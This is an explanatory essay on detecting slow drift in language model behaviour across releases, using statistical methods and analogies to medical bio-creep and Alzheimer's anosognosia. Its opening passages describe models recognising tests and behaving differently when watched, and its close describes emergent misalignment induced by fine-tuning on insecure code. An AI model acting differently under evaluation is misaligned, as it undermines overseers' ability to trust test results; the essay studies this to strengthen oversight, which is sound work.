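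For Mythos 5, then, the supposed simulation may have been partly an excuse. Awareness of a test may make one version behave better because it thinks someone is watching and another behave worse because it thinks nothing is real, so a developer can't subtract a fixed amount for awareness, as a clinician does for practice. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has reasoned that the situation is simulated. Good behaviour in an obvious test is weaker evidence, because the model may have behaved well only because it was being tested.

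Test awareness also seems to be increasing from one release to the next. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had recognised a test and let this influence a real choice in 35% of audit conversations, compared with 43% for Mythos 5.2, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Anthropic bases these judgments on signals inside the models, so they can include awareness that a model never mentions.

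As cheema points out, the figures don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much. But they give a rough idea of the possible effect. If awareness turned bad behaviour into good in every additional conversation, the measured rate of misbehaviour would fall by 8 points without any improvement in ordinary use. That is twice the fall needed to hide a real decline of 4 points.

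More realistic tests would reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes scenarios that models could not reliably tell apart from real use. A developer looking for drift could give both versions each task in two forms, one realistic and one obviously a test. If the new version's rate of misbehaviour were 6 percentage points lower than the old one's on the obvious tests but only 1 point lower on the realistic ones, the other 5 points would probably be a response to being tested. Realism may also make a task harder, but that effect cancels out if it is the same for both versions. The developer would still have to check how often each version recognises the realistic tasks as tests, because a newer model may be better at spotting those too.

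## How can many small changes be caught when no single one is detectable?

Developers who release several versions a year often compare each one only with the version before. This works well for catching sudden faults. *Alteron* (2026), a tool that tests text classifiers this way, flagged 16 regressions in a trial with three successive updates, 11 of them serious enough to block a release. But a series of small losses can pass every comparison.

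Suppose a test's minimum detectable drift is 3 points, so it detects a loss of that size 80% of the time, and honesty falls by 1 point at every release. The standard error is 3/2.8, or 1.07 points. Each loss is smaller than that, so the test detects it only about 15% of the time. If the developer compares every version with the first one instead, the loss grows while the noise stays about the same:

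| Releases since the first version | Total loss | Chance of detection against the previous version | Chance of detection against the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 point | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 2 points | 15% | 46% |
| 3 | 3 points | 15% | 80% |
| 4 | 4 points | 15% | 96% |
| 6 | 6 points | 15% | over 99.9% |

If each comparison uses fresh answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the six step-by-step tests will raise an alarm. But the developer could easily dismiss that alarm, because six comparisons of an unchanged model would produce at least one alarm 26% of the time, and a repeat test of the flagged version would usually find nothing.

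### Bio-creep in medicine

Drug researchers call this problem bio-creep. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is no more than a set margin worse than an existing one. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine trials, explains that if one trial finds drug B non-inferior to drug A, and the next finds drug C non-inferior to drug B, C may have lost much of A's original benefit without any trial showing it. The article recommends basing the margin partly on the original trials of A against a placebo.

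In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in software that learns from data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had proposed letting manufacturers update such software under rules agreed in advance, without a new review each time. Feng and colleagues simulated several rules for a program that sorts patients into two groups, such as sick and healthy. They tracked its sensitivity (the share of sick people it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other.

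In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns. Every update was acceptable compared with the version it replaced, but each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement. The table shows the program's average sensitivity at the end:

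| Rule for approving an update | Steady decline | Rise, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update only with the latest version lowered sensitivity by 7 points in the first simulation, and specificity by about as much. Comparing with the first version prevented this but did badly in the second simulation, because once the program had improved, an update could lose much of the gain and still beat the first version. This rule approved about 42 updates, both good and bad, while the more cautious rules approved two or three.

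The last rule in the table is one of two that Feng and colleagues proposed. A new version has to pass against every version approved so far, starting with the oldest, and testing stops at the first failure. An error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals in any 15 steps. Each round of tests uses part of this budget, which becomes available again when the round leaves the 15-step window. The second rule also refills the budget when a version proves better than earlier ones.

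This protection slows good updates. When every proposal was 4 points better than the latest approved version, sensitivity over the whole run averaged 75.3% under the stricter rule and 77.1% under the rule that compared proposals only with that version, though it ended at about 80% under both.

The simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. When conditions varied so that worse updates sometimes looked better, some of them passed the stricter rule, and the final sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% with no updates. A language model developer can avoid this failure by keeping the test questions fixed, but the questions may gradually become less like what users ask.

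The FDA already uses a partly fixed baseline for medical devices. Its guidance lets manufacturers make several changes without a new submission, but they must compare each changed device with the one the agency most recently cleared, not with their own last modification. They should also assess multiple changes separately and together, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on Submitting 510(k)s for Changes to Existing Devices*, a summary of the rules by the law firm AGG. The baseline moves whenever the agency clears a new device.

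Some new methods for AI agents have no such protection. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a test for agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. The test compares each update with the current version and aims to reject those that are at least 10 points worse. The guarantee on the agent's final performance allows a loss of up to 10 points for every accepted update that is slightly worse, so in theory the losses could add up. They did not in the paper's experiments, where the largest average fall from an earlier peak over 30 rounds was 0.27 points in any of the six settings, compared with 8.48 for a rule that accepted any update with a higher score. But those agents were trying to improve the score being measured, whereas honesty could drift while a developer was working on something else.

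### Fixed baselines, trends and cumulative sums

Comparing each new version with a fixed baseline is the simplest remedy and the best way to show the total change. The second simulation by Feng and colleagues shows why the first version should not be the only baseline. If honesty rises from 90% to 95% and then falls to 91%, the latest version still looks better than the first. Also comparing it with the best earlier version would reveal the 4-point loss. The highest score is probably partly due to luck, though, so the developer should retest that version with fresh answers.

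The baseline also needs a precise score, because every later comparison depends on it. If chance makes the first version look 1 point more honest than it is, every later version will seem to have lost a point. Different questions may be hard for versions that are far apart, which weakens the correlation between their scores and makes a paired comparison less precise.

To fit a trend, the developer plots every version's score against its release number and draws the line that fits best. In the example above, a single version's score has a standard error of about 0.76 points if the errors are independent. With seven versions, the slope of the line has a standard error of 0.14 points per release, so a fall of 1 point per release is about seven standard errors. If the developer compares only the first and last versions, the same decline is 5.6 standard errors. With only three versions, fitting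 a line has no advantage over that comparison, because the middle score doesn't affect the slope.

Real scores also change for reasons other than measurement noise. Across the three generations of models that Fan and colleagues tested, scores changed by an average of 8 points from one generation to the next, with no consistent direction. If such changes typically left a score 4 points above or below the trend line, the standard error of the slope over seven versions would be about 0.77 points, and a fall of 1 point per release could easily be chance.

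A developer who must estimate this scatter from the series itself needs even stronger evidence. With five versions, as in Anthropic's 2026 Claude Opus series, a slope must be 3.2 standard errors from zero to be significant, instead of the usual 1.96. The calculation also assumes that each version departs from the line independently of the others. If versions inherit changes from their predecessors, a few random steps in the same direction can look like a trend.

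Medical researchers use a similar method to find the shortest effective treatment. If they test shorter and shorter courses in separate trials, each against the last one that passed, small losses of effectiveness can build up unnoticed, which is called bio-creep. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* instead tests all the durations in one trial and fits a curve through the results. A developer can likewise run all the old versions together, though model versions may lack the natural order and usually smooth effect that durations have.

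A cumulative-sum chart is designed for a small loss that lasts. Page introduced the method in 1954 for quality control, according to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025). To look for a decline, the developer calculates

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + (b − xᵢ) − K),

where b is the baseline score, xᵢ is the score of version i, and K is an allowance for small random shortfalls. The sum starts at zero and can't go below it, so good scores early on don't hide a later decline. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit, H. The best allowance is half the size of the shift the developer wants to detect, as the University of the Aegean's *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explains.

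In this invented run, the baseline is 90%, each score has a standard error of 1 point, K is 0.5 and H is 4. True honesty falls by 1.5 points at version 4 and stays at that lower level.

| Version | Score | Shortfall (b − x) | Shortfall minus 0.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.8% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 90.4% | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 88.4% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 88.7% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
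| 6 | 88.2% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 88.9% | 1.1 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 88.3% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 |

No version falls short by 1.96 points, so none would fail a separate comparison with the baseline. The sum passes 4 at version 8 because the shortfalls accumulate. With these settings, an unchanged model would cause a false alarm only about once in 340 versions, but the chart would need about eight versions on average to detect a lasting loss of 1 point. That delay is short on a production line, but a company that releases five models a year would take more than a year and a half to release eight. The chart would be more useful for internal candidates, or for daily tests like Vasilyev's.

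Cumulative sums also need careful calibration. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used them to look for declining performance within long conversations. A rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected deliberately introduced drift in only 6 of 18 conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. In ordinary conversations, performance fell from the first turn, so there was no stable period to use as a baseline. A developer who starts a chart after several releases may also lack a stable baseline.

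### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

All these methods involve repeated testing, and each test is another chance for noise to cross the threshold. The same thing happens within a single comparison if the developer keeps checking the results as answers arrive. The measured difference between two identical models fluctuates by chance, and a developer who stops as soon as it looks significant will be stopping at a random extreme. Checking after each of five equal batches raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 14%, and 20 checks raise it to about 25%.

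One way to control errors across releases is to divide the 5% error budget among them. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, use this approach to approve updates to AI systems that analyse data. Their method gives update r a share of 6/(π²r²). These shares never total more than one, however many updates there are. In their two examples, the systems' rate of false positive findings reached 9.8% and 18.3% when every update went ahead unchecked, but stayed below the 5% target with the checks.

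A developer could use the same schedule for drift alarms. The first release would have a 3% false alarm rate and the sixth 0.08%, which would raise the sixth release's threshold to about 3.3 standard errors. In the example of a 1-point loss per release, the chance of detecting the 4-point loss at the fourth release would fall from 96% to about 73%, but the test would still detect the 6-point loss at the sixth about 99% of the time.

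### Betting against "no change"

An anytime-valid test keeps the false alarm rate within its set limit for a comparison, however often the developer checks the data and whenever they decide to stop. It is easiest to understand as a series of bets.

Suppose a developer compares the old and new versions using only the questions that one answers honestly and the other does not, as in McNemar's test. The developer starts with an imaginary account of $1 and, before each of these questions, bets 20% of it at even odds that the old version will be the honest one. A win multiplies the account by 1.2 and a loss by 0.8.

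If the versions are equally honest, the bets are fair, so the account doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check the account after every question and declare a change if it reaches $20, with a false alarm rate of no more than 5%.

Suppose the old version wins 60% of the disagreements. After 100 disagreements, the account holds about $7.50. After 150, it holds $20.50, which is enough to declare a change. If each version had won 75 of those 150, the account would have shrunk to 5 cents.

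This freedom requires more disagreements. An ordinary test planned for a single look would find the same 60–40 split significant after about 96, but the developer would have to choose the sample size in advance. *PACE* (2026), which uses a betting test to decide whether agents should accept updates, points out that too small a sample misses modest improvements and too large a one wastes effort. A betting test can stop early when the change is large. If the old version won 80% of the disagreements and the developer bet 60% of the account each time, about 16 disagreements would usually be enough.

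Each release still needs its own test, so false alarms can add up across releases. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses betting tests and gives each successive test a smaller share of one error budget. *PACE* controls each decision separately, because a correction across rounds was so conservative that it sometimes missed a real improvement. For drift, the right balance between false alarms and missed changes depends on how much work it takes to investigate a false alarm.

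### A betting test for language models

Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a betting test that can detect more than a change in the average. Both versions answer the same prompts, and a scoring program gives each answer a number between 0 and 1, for example for how toxic it is. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how the two sets of scores differ and uses this to bet on the next batch. For each prompt, the account changes as follows:

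new account = old account × [1 + φ(old version's score) − φ(new version's score)]/e^ε.

Here φ is the network's output, and ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the tester will accept. A larger ε makes the account shrink faster, so the bets have to win more to reach $20. With ε = 0.0038, the charge over 1,000 prompts reduces the account by a factor of about 45.

The tolerance is a distance between two sets of scores, not a number of percentage points. The distance is defined by how well networks of this type can tell the two sets apart. This makes the tolerance hard to choose directly, so Richter and colleagues based it on changes that a tester might consider harmless. For example, changing the randomness and length settings of Llama 3 8B produced a distance of 0.0038.

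They first tested for any change at all, with ε at zero. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 1.1 7B, saving ten stages of each model. For Llama, the test detected even the stages closest to the original almost 80% of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. More heavily altered stages needed fewer prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% when they compared each original model with itself.

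They then trained five Llama models, each on a different group of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics or writing code. All five became more toxic, and one became more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less. With low tolerances, the test detected the increase in all five models every time within 4,000 prompts.

The team also tested translation between English and two other languages. They set the tolerance at 0.0072, the distance produced by adding examples to Llama's prompt. Replacing Llama with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, raised the average translation score from 0.17 to 0.30, and the test nearly always detected the change within 100 prompts. Because the change was so large, this result is little help in estimating how many prompts would be needed to detect slow drift. The test also isn't designed to find behaviour that appears only in rare situations.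 Its estimates of distance kept rising with more data, so the same tolerance may be stricter in one test than in another.

How a developer uses the tolerance matters more for slow drift than its exact value. If each new version becomes the baseline for the next, with a fresh tolerance of 0.0038, every release could move almost that far and still pass the betting test, even when the test works correctly. If the changes all went in the same direction, 20 releases could move the model by almost 0.076, the distance Richter and colleagues measured between Llama and the version trained to refuse less.

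A developer can catch many small changes by comparing each new version with the original baseline and applying one tolerance to the total change. Richter and colleagues describe an outside auditor who does this by comparing a company's current model with the version a regulator certified. If the developer intends a change larger than the tolerance, it can choose a new baseline, but it should record how far that baseline is from the old one so that the total change remains visible.

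### Keeping old versions runnable

A stored score from the first version isn't an adequate baseline, because the test conditions may have changed since then. Drug researchers have the same problem when they compare a new treatment with an old placebo trial. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's benefit over placebo may be smaller today than when researchers last measured it.

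A model's results can similarly change overnight. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), database code written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security check the next, perhaps because the service running the model had changed. This was one result in a small manual study, and ordinary randomness could also explain it. Kaplan's scores are stronger evidence that conditions affect results, because they varied by up to about 3 points between servers for an unmodified model.

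The developer should therefore keep each old version's weights, instructions, tools and settings, and run the first version, the best earlier one and the new one together on the same servers. The old versions' stored answers can then be used to check the test set-up. If an old version's new score differs from its original score by more than noise, something in the set-up has changed, because the weights are the same.

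Keeping working copies of old versions also lets a developer investigate past changes. If the latest version scores 6 points lower on honesty than the first, the developer can test the versions in between to see whether the loss was gradual or sudden. It can also test old versions for traits that nobody measured at the time. For example, when OpenAI added a sycophancy test after its 2025 failure, running that test on older models could have shown whether the problem had been growing before the update. Outside testers usually lose this option when a company withdraws a model, and can then study only the answers they saved.

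## Why do patients stop noticing their own decline?

The methods described so far depend on repeated testing. Asking patients whether their memory is getting worse takes much less effort, and doctors routinely do it. But patients with Alzheimer's disease often become worse at judging their own memory as it fails.

### Unawareness and denial

Anosognosia, the loss of awareness caused by the illness itself, affects 20% to 80% of people with Alzheimer's dementia, according to *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*. The range is probably so wide because studies measure awareness differently and include patients at different stages.

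A patient in denial is at least partly aware of the problem but can't accept it. Other patients know that their memory is failing but don't say so. *Understanding factors associated with the trajectory of subjective cognitive complaints* (Cacciamani, Bercu and colleagues, 2023) mentions fear of stigma and of losing independence as possible reasons. Both groups may tell a doctor that their memory is fine, so that answer alone doesn't show that a patient has anosognosia.

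A patient's mood also doesn't show whether they are in denial or simply unaware of their illness. *Self-reported and informant-reported memory functioning and awareness* (Rios Silva, Moser and colleagues, 2016) cites a study in which less aware patients were also less depressed. This might mean that denial protects against depression, but patients who don't know they are ill also have less reason to be sad.

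Prediction tasks are more useful because they give patients little reason to hide anything. In *Anosognosia in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2021), Bastin, Giacomelli and colleagues asked 44 patients with mild cognitive impairment to learn 20 word pairs. They then saw the first word of each pair and tried to recall the second. When patients couldn't recall it, they predicted whether they would recognise it among five options.

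Over the next four years, 23 of the patients developed Alzheimer's disease. At the start of the study, these 23 had overestimated how well they would recognise the words, and their predictions were no better than chance. They had no such difficulty in a similar task based on general knowledge. Denial would probably have made them overconfident in both tasks, so a failure to judge new memories is the better explanation.

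### Three ways to measure awareness

*The Role of Dyads in Subjective Reporting and Prediction of Cognitive Worsening* (Pérez-Blanco, Nieto-Vieites and colleagues, 2025) lists three main ways to assess how well patients understand their condition. A clinician can interview the patient and make a judgement. Researchers can compare the patient's account with test scores, or ask the patient and an informant (someone who knows the patient well) the same questions and subtract one score from the other.

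Patients' answers in an interview depend heavily on the question. In *Unawareness of deficits in mild cognitive impairment*, Moore, Lund and Russell (2026) describe two studies that each asked patients a single question. In one, 58.2% said they did not have more memory problems than most people. In the other, only 4.6% said their memory had not become worse. Moore, Lund and Russell treat both answers as signs of unawareness, but a patient can notice a decline and still believe that most people have just as many memory problems.

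Test scores are more objective, but practice effects can raise them and make a patient's account look more accurate than it is. *Diagnostic blind spot in clinical manifestations*, a study of 331 people without cognitive impairment, calculated a reliable change index from three years of memory tests and compared it with how much the participants thought they had declined over the same period.

Most of the studies below use an informant. Vannini, Hanseeuw and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory of Unawareness of Memory Decline*, studied Colombian families in which a rare gene variant causes Alzheimer's disease in midlife. Carriers typically develop dementia at about 49. Each participant answered 15 questions about everyday memory, such as how often they forgot people's names, on a scale from 0 (never) to 3 (often). A partner, usually a spouse or sibling, answered the same questions about the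 participant. The discrepancy score is the participant's total minus the partner's:

| Group | Own total | Partner's total | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,983 relatives without the variant | 13.7 | 9.8 | +3.9 |
| 337 carriers without impairment | 13.6 | 11.4 | +2.2 |
| 59 carriers with impairment | 23.7 | 32.1 | −8.4 |

The impaired carriers still had some awareness of their decline. They reported far more problems than other participants did, but their partners reported even more. Individual scores in this group ranged from −36 to +37, so some impaired carriers reported many more problems than their partners did.

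A score of zero means that the two people agree, though both could be wrong. The healthy relatives scored almost 4 points above zero, so a carrier who scores zero may already have lost some awareness.

### When awareness fades

Until about age 35, or 14 years before dementia typically begins, the carriers reported significantly more memory problems than their partners did. The relatives without the variant also reported more problems than their partners did, up to age 60, so early complaints were not a specific sign of disease. Everyone in the study had a parent with the variant and knew of the family risk, which may have made them unusually watchful.

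After 35, carriers began to complain more than non-carriers of the same age, so they had noticed some change. But their partners' complaints about them rose faster. By about 43, six years before the expected onset of dementia, carriers reported significantly fewer problems in themselves than their partners reported in them, which is how Vannini and colleagues define anosognosia. After 52, when most carriers would have dementia, their complaints were no longer significantly higher than those of non-carriers.

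These ages are approximate, partly because the study compared people of different ages instead of following the same people over time. Each is also the age at which a difference became statistically significant, so it depends partly on sample size. With more carriers, anosognosia would probably have appeared to start earlier.

Studies that follow the same people over time usually place the loss of awareness closer to dementia. *Evolution of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease and its relationship to amyloid* (Hanseeuw et al., 2020) followed 1,070 people. Among those who went from normal cognition to mild impairment, awareness was heightened until 1.6 years before they were diagnosed with mild impairment, then declined. Those who went from mild impairment to dementia reached anosognosia, or unawareness of their own impairment, 3.2 years before dementia began.

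Wilson and colleagues (2015) followed 2,092 older people who had no cognitive impairment at the start, 239 of whom later developed dementia. *Awareness of Memory Loss Can Decline Up To Three Years Before Alzheimer's* (Neuroscience News, 2015) reports that awareness of memory loss was stable until an average of 2.6 years before dementia and then fell sharply. The team also examined the brains of 385 participants who had died. Awareness fell faster in people with three kinds of brain damage, and there was no sign of a fall without them.

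This study is weaker evidence of lost awareness than it seems. It used participants' ratings of their own memory to predict their test scores, and treated the gap between the actual and predicted scores as a measure of awareness. But the ratings and test scores had a correlation of only 0.26, which means the gap would have a correlation of about 0.97 with the test scores (√(1 − 0.26²)). The sharp fall in "awareness" was therefore probably mostly a sharp fall in memory. People's ratings did not follow that fall, but the ratings may never have been very accurate.

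Awareness varies much more before dementia than during it. In *Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, Tsouvala, Moraitou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 studies. Some found heightened awareness in people with early signs of the disease but normal cognitive test scores, and others found reduced awareness. Results for mild cognitive impairment were also mixed, but studies of people with dementia consistently found large losses of awareness.

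### Does unawareness predict dementia?

Moore and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that followed people with mild cognitive impairment. Six found a significant link between unawareness and later dementia, and one found none. The other four found a possible link but either did not test it or fell short of significance. Three of the five best studies found a significant link, and the other two did not test for one.

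The choice of questionnaire can change the result. In a study by Tabert and colleagues, patients who reported fewer problems than their informants on one questionnaire about daily activities were 4.4 times as likely to develop Alzheimer's disease, but on another the ratio was 2.6 and not quite statistically significant. Rios Silva and colleagues found that discrepancy scores predicted dementia little better than guessing, but their study included only 34 patients, too few to rule out a useful link.

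Unawareness is also hard to separate from the severity of the illness. A discrepancy score falls when the patient reports fewer problems or when the informant reports more, and an informant who reports many problems may be describing a sicker patient. For example, Gifford and colleagues studied 1,843 patients and found that the odds of dementia were 2.2 times as high when only the informant complained as when nobody did. This shows that the informant's complaint is informative, but it doesn't show that the patient's lack of complaint adds any information.

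A better test is to compare patients whose informants report similar problems. If unawareness matters in itself, those who complain less should be more likely to develop dementia. Results from Chang and colleagues, who studied 676 people, suggest the opposite. The hazard ratio was 5.14 when both the patient and the informant complained, and 2.32 when only the informant did. But 83.1% of the patients with no complaints of their own developed dementia, compared with 44.4% of those with many. The study reported no significance test for either comparison.

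Gerretsen and colleagues provide some of the better evidence for a separate effect. After adjusting for dementia severity and cognitive performance at the start, they found that unawareness still predicted Alzheimer's disease within five years among their 499 patients. But their measure of unawareness also included the informant's report, which may describe problems that the tests missed.

### The petrified self

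One explanation is that patients rely on an outdated picture of themselves. Most people revise their view of their own memory when they keep forgetting things, but someone who can't form lasting memories of those failures has no reason to. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, review the evidence for this account, which two of them helped to develop.

The account fits the fact that patients usually remember the distant past better than recent events. More direct evidence comes from a study in which patients with Alzheimer's disease estimated their own performance on a memory test. Their estimates were more accurate after the test than before it, but an hour later they were as inaccurate as before the test. The patients could apparently recognise that they had done badly, but they did not retain that knowledge.

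A rival explanation is that patients fail to register their errors properly in the first place because of a problem in the brain systems that monitor mistakes, which depend heavily on the frontal lobes. Tsouvala and colleagues describe a study in which almost half of the patients with mild Alzheimer's disease overestimated their memory and did not revise their estimates after direct feedback, which forgetting can't easily explain. In another study, people who later developed the disease had a fairly normal early brain response to their own errors, but a weaker late response, which is linked to conscious awareness of errors.

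*Episodic Memory Impairment Mediates the Loss of Awareness in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Gagliardi and Vannini, 2022) compared the two explanations in 895 people. People with more of the Alzheimer's protein amyloid tended to be less aware of their problems. In those with mild impairment, poor memory statistically accounted for part of this link, but poor executive functioning (planning and self-control) did not. This favours the petrified self explanation, though the study measured executive functioning with the Trail Making Test, which may not capture how well people monitor their own errors.

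Both accounts could be right, for different patients or even for the same one. Bastin and colleagues found that, among patients who later developed Alzheimer's disease, those less aware of their decline tended to have less grey matter in part of the left frontal lobe. They suggest that this damage makes it harder for patients to suppress outdated beliefs about themselves. If so, both old memories and poor control over them would play a part.

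"Petrified" is also too strong if taken literally. The Colombian carriers' average complaint score rose from 11.6 among those under 27 to 18.6 among those over 52, so their view of themselves did change, but not enough to match their decline. Lenzoni and colleagues stress that the metaphor does not mean people with dementia are immune to change.

### Why more self-reports don't help

Averaging reduces ordinary noise, but anosognosia produces an error that grows with the deficit and pushes every answer in the same direction. In the invented example below, a patient's true number of memory problems rises while the share that the patient notices falls:

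| True problems | Share noticed | Problems reported | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 80% | 16 | −4 |
| 30 | 50% | 15 | −15 |
| 40 | 30% | 12 | −28 |

Suppose that each report also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 4 problems. If the patient answers 16 times at the last stage and the noise is independent, the average has a standard error of 1. The 95% interval runs from about 10 to 14, but the true number is 40. More answers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The same would happen with a language model whose self-reports became less accurate as its behaviour got worse.

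The number of reported problems also falls from 16 to 12 while the true number doubles. Complaints fall whenever the share of problems noticed shrinks by a larger factor than the number of problems grows. If problems increase by half, for instance, complaints fall once the share noticed drops by more than a third. A low score can therefore come from a healthy person or a very ill one.

Wolfsgruber and colleagues found signs that patients stop noticing their own decline. They asked 417 people with mild cognitive impairment whether their memory had become worse. Alzheimer's disease later developed in 5.4% of those who had noticed a decline but weren't worried, about 20% of those who had noticed one and were worried, and 31.6% of those who had noticed none. The last figure is very uncertain because that group contained only 19 people, six of whom developed the disease.

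Cacciamani and colleagues followed people at French memory clinics for five years. Complaints stayed flat in the group whose test scores fell steeply. Those with mild complaints developed dementia at a rate of 309 cases per 1,000 person-years, compared with 231 among those with moderate complaints. The mild and moderate groups had 104 and 155 people, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the people who complained less were clearly not at lower risk.

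Doctors would most like to detect a decline from a change in the patient's self-reports, but that change may be especially uninformative. *Longitudinal changes in participant and informant reports of subjective cognitive complaints* (Numbers, Lam and colleagues, 2023) followed 873 older people in Sydney. Every two years, researchers asked participants and their informants whether they had noticed difficulties with the participant's memory. Participants who complained at the start had a higher risk of dementia over ten years. However, an increase in participants' complaints over the first six years did not significantly predict dementia, while an increase in informants' complaints did.

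### When the standard changes

A self-report can also change because the person's standards have changed. A patient who has lived with severe pain may come to call moderate pain "mild". Researchers call this response shift. *The Role of Response-Shift in Studies Assessing Quality of Life Outcomes* also applies the term to changes in what patients value most and in how they define a good life. Unlike anosognosia, response shift requires no loss of awareness, and it can be a healthy way to adapt.

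The usual way to look for response shift is the then-test. *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life* used this method with patients who had surgery for brain tumours. Six months later, the patients rated their current health and then re-rated their health at the start of the study. A nurse told them to judge their earlier health as they now saw it, rather than try to remember their original answers.

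Suppose a patient rates her health at 70 out of 100 before treatment and at 70 again six months later. Looking back, she now rates her earlier health at 85. The calculation is:

response shift = then-test − original rating = 85 − 70 = +15

adjusted change = current rating − then-test = 70 − 85 = −15

By her current standard, her health has fallen by 15 points, although her two original ratings were identical.

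The result depends on her memory of how she felt six months ago. If she remembers her earlier health as 10 points better than it was, an accurate then-test would have been 75, and the real fall is only 5 points. *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change*, a study of older hospital patients, concludes that this kind of error is likely and that researchers should allow for it. Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues (2015) make a similar objection in the title of their paper, *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*.

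The then-test is particularly risky for patients with memory loss. Someone with an outdated picture of their abilities might rely on that picture to rate both the past and the present. The two ratings would then match, and the test would show no decline.

### Informants make mistakes too

Informants are often better judges than patients once the illness has begun. Among the Colombian carriers, partners' complaints correlated with memory test scores at a strength of 0.64, compared with 0.46 for the carriers' own complaints. Informants seem to have less of an advantage before there is measurable impairment. In *Discrimination between stability and worsening in participants without objective cognitive impairment*, a study of 130 older adults, both kinds of report predicted later decline about equally well, but neither was very accurate.

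A complaint made only by the participant can even be a bad sign. Pérez-Blanco and colleagues followed 175 people without measurable impairment and found that those who complained when their informants did not were more likely to get worse than those whose informants agreed with them. Perhaps they had noticed changes that others could not yet see. However, *Diminished awareness, rather than hyperawareness* (Incesoy and Düzel, 2025) found in a larger study that reduced awareness was the better sign of progression, even in people who had complaints but no measurable impairment.

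Moore and colleagues warn that an informant's reliability may depend on the strain of caring for the patient, the informant's mood and the quality of the relationship between them, but they do not estimate how large these effects are. For example, an exhausted daughter might notice every lapse, while a husband who has taken over the household finances may not realise how much his wife can no longer do.

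There is little direct evidence on mood. Rios Silva and colleagues found that informants reported more memory problems at follow-up when patients had more symptoms of depression. This was one of more than 100 correlations in a very small study, so it may well be due to chance. Even if the correlation is real, depression may have worsened the patients' memory rather than changed how informants saw it.

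How close an informant is to the patient may matter less than expected. The informants in the Sydney study included spouses, children and friends, and had known the participants for 45 years on average. When Numbers and colleagues adjusted for the type and length of the relationship, the informants' reports predicted dementia about as well as before. The study did not compare the accuracy of different kinds of informant, so it doesn't show that a friend is as accurate as a spouse.

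The discrepancy score is the patient's total minus the informant's, so any error in the informant's ratings changes it. If a patient's total is 12 and a calm informant's is 14, the score is −2. If a strained informant gives the same patient 20, the score is −8, and the patient seems less aware. If the same informant answers every year, a constant bias would cancel out of the year-to-year change. But the strain of caring is likely to grow as the patient gets worse, so the bias may grow too and look like a further loss of awareness.

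Many patients have no suitable informant. In the study by Chang and colleagues, only 62% of participants could provide one. Those who have an informant may not have the same one every year. If a patient's wife dies and his son answers the questions instead, the discrepancy score may change even if the patient has not.

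## Can a language model report its own drift?

Language models are easier to question than patients, because a developer can ask every version the same questions thousands of times and doesn't need a spouse or friend to confirm the answers. But self-reports can reveal drift only if they change when the model's behaviour does.

### Self-reports that followed behaviour

The strongest evidence that language models can report their own drift comes from *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), which tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To make the models harmful, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each size on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 programming tasks with insecure code. Narrow training like this can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects,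 an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers then tried to reverse it by training the harmful copies on correct answers or secure code. Including the three originals, the experiment had 15 models.

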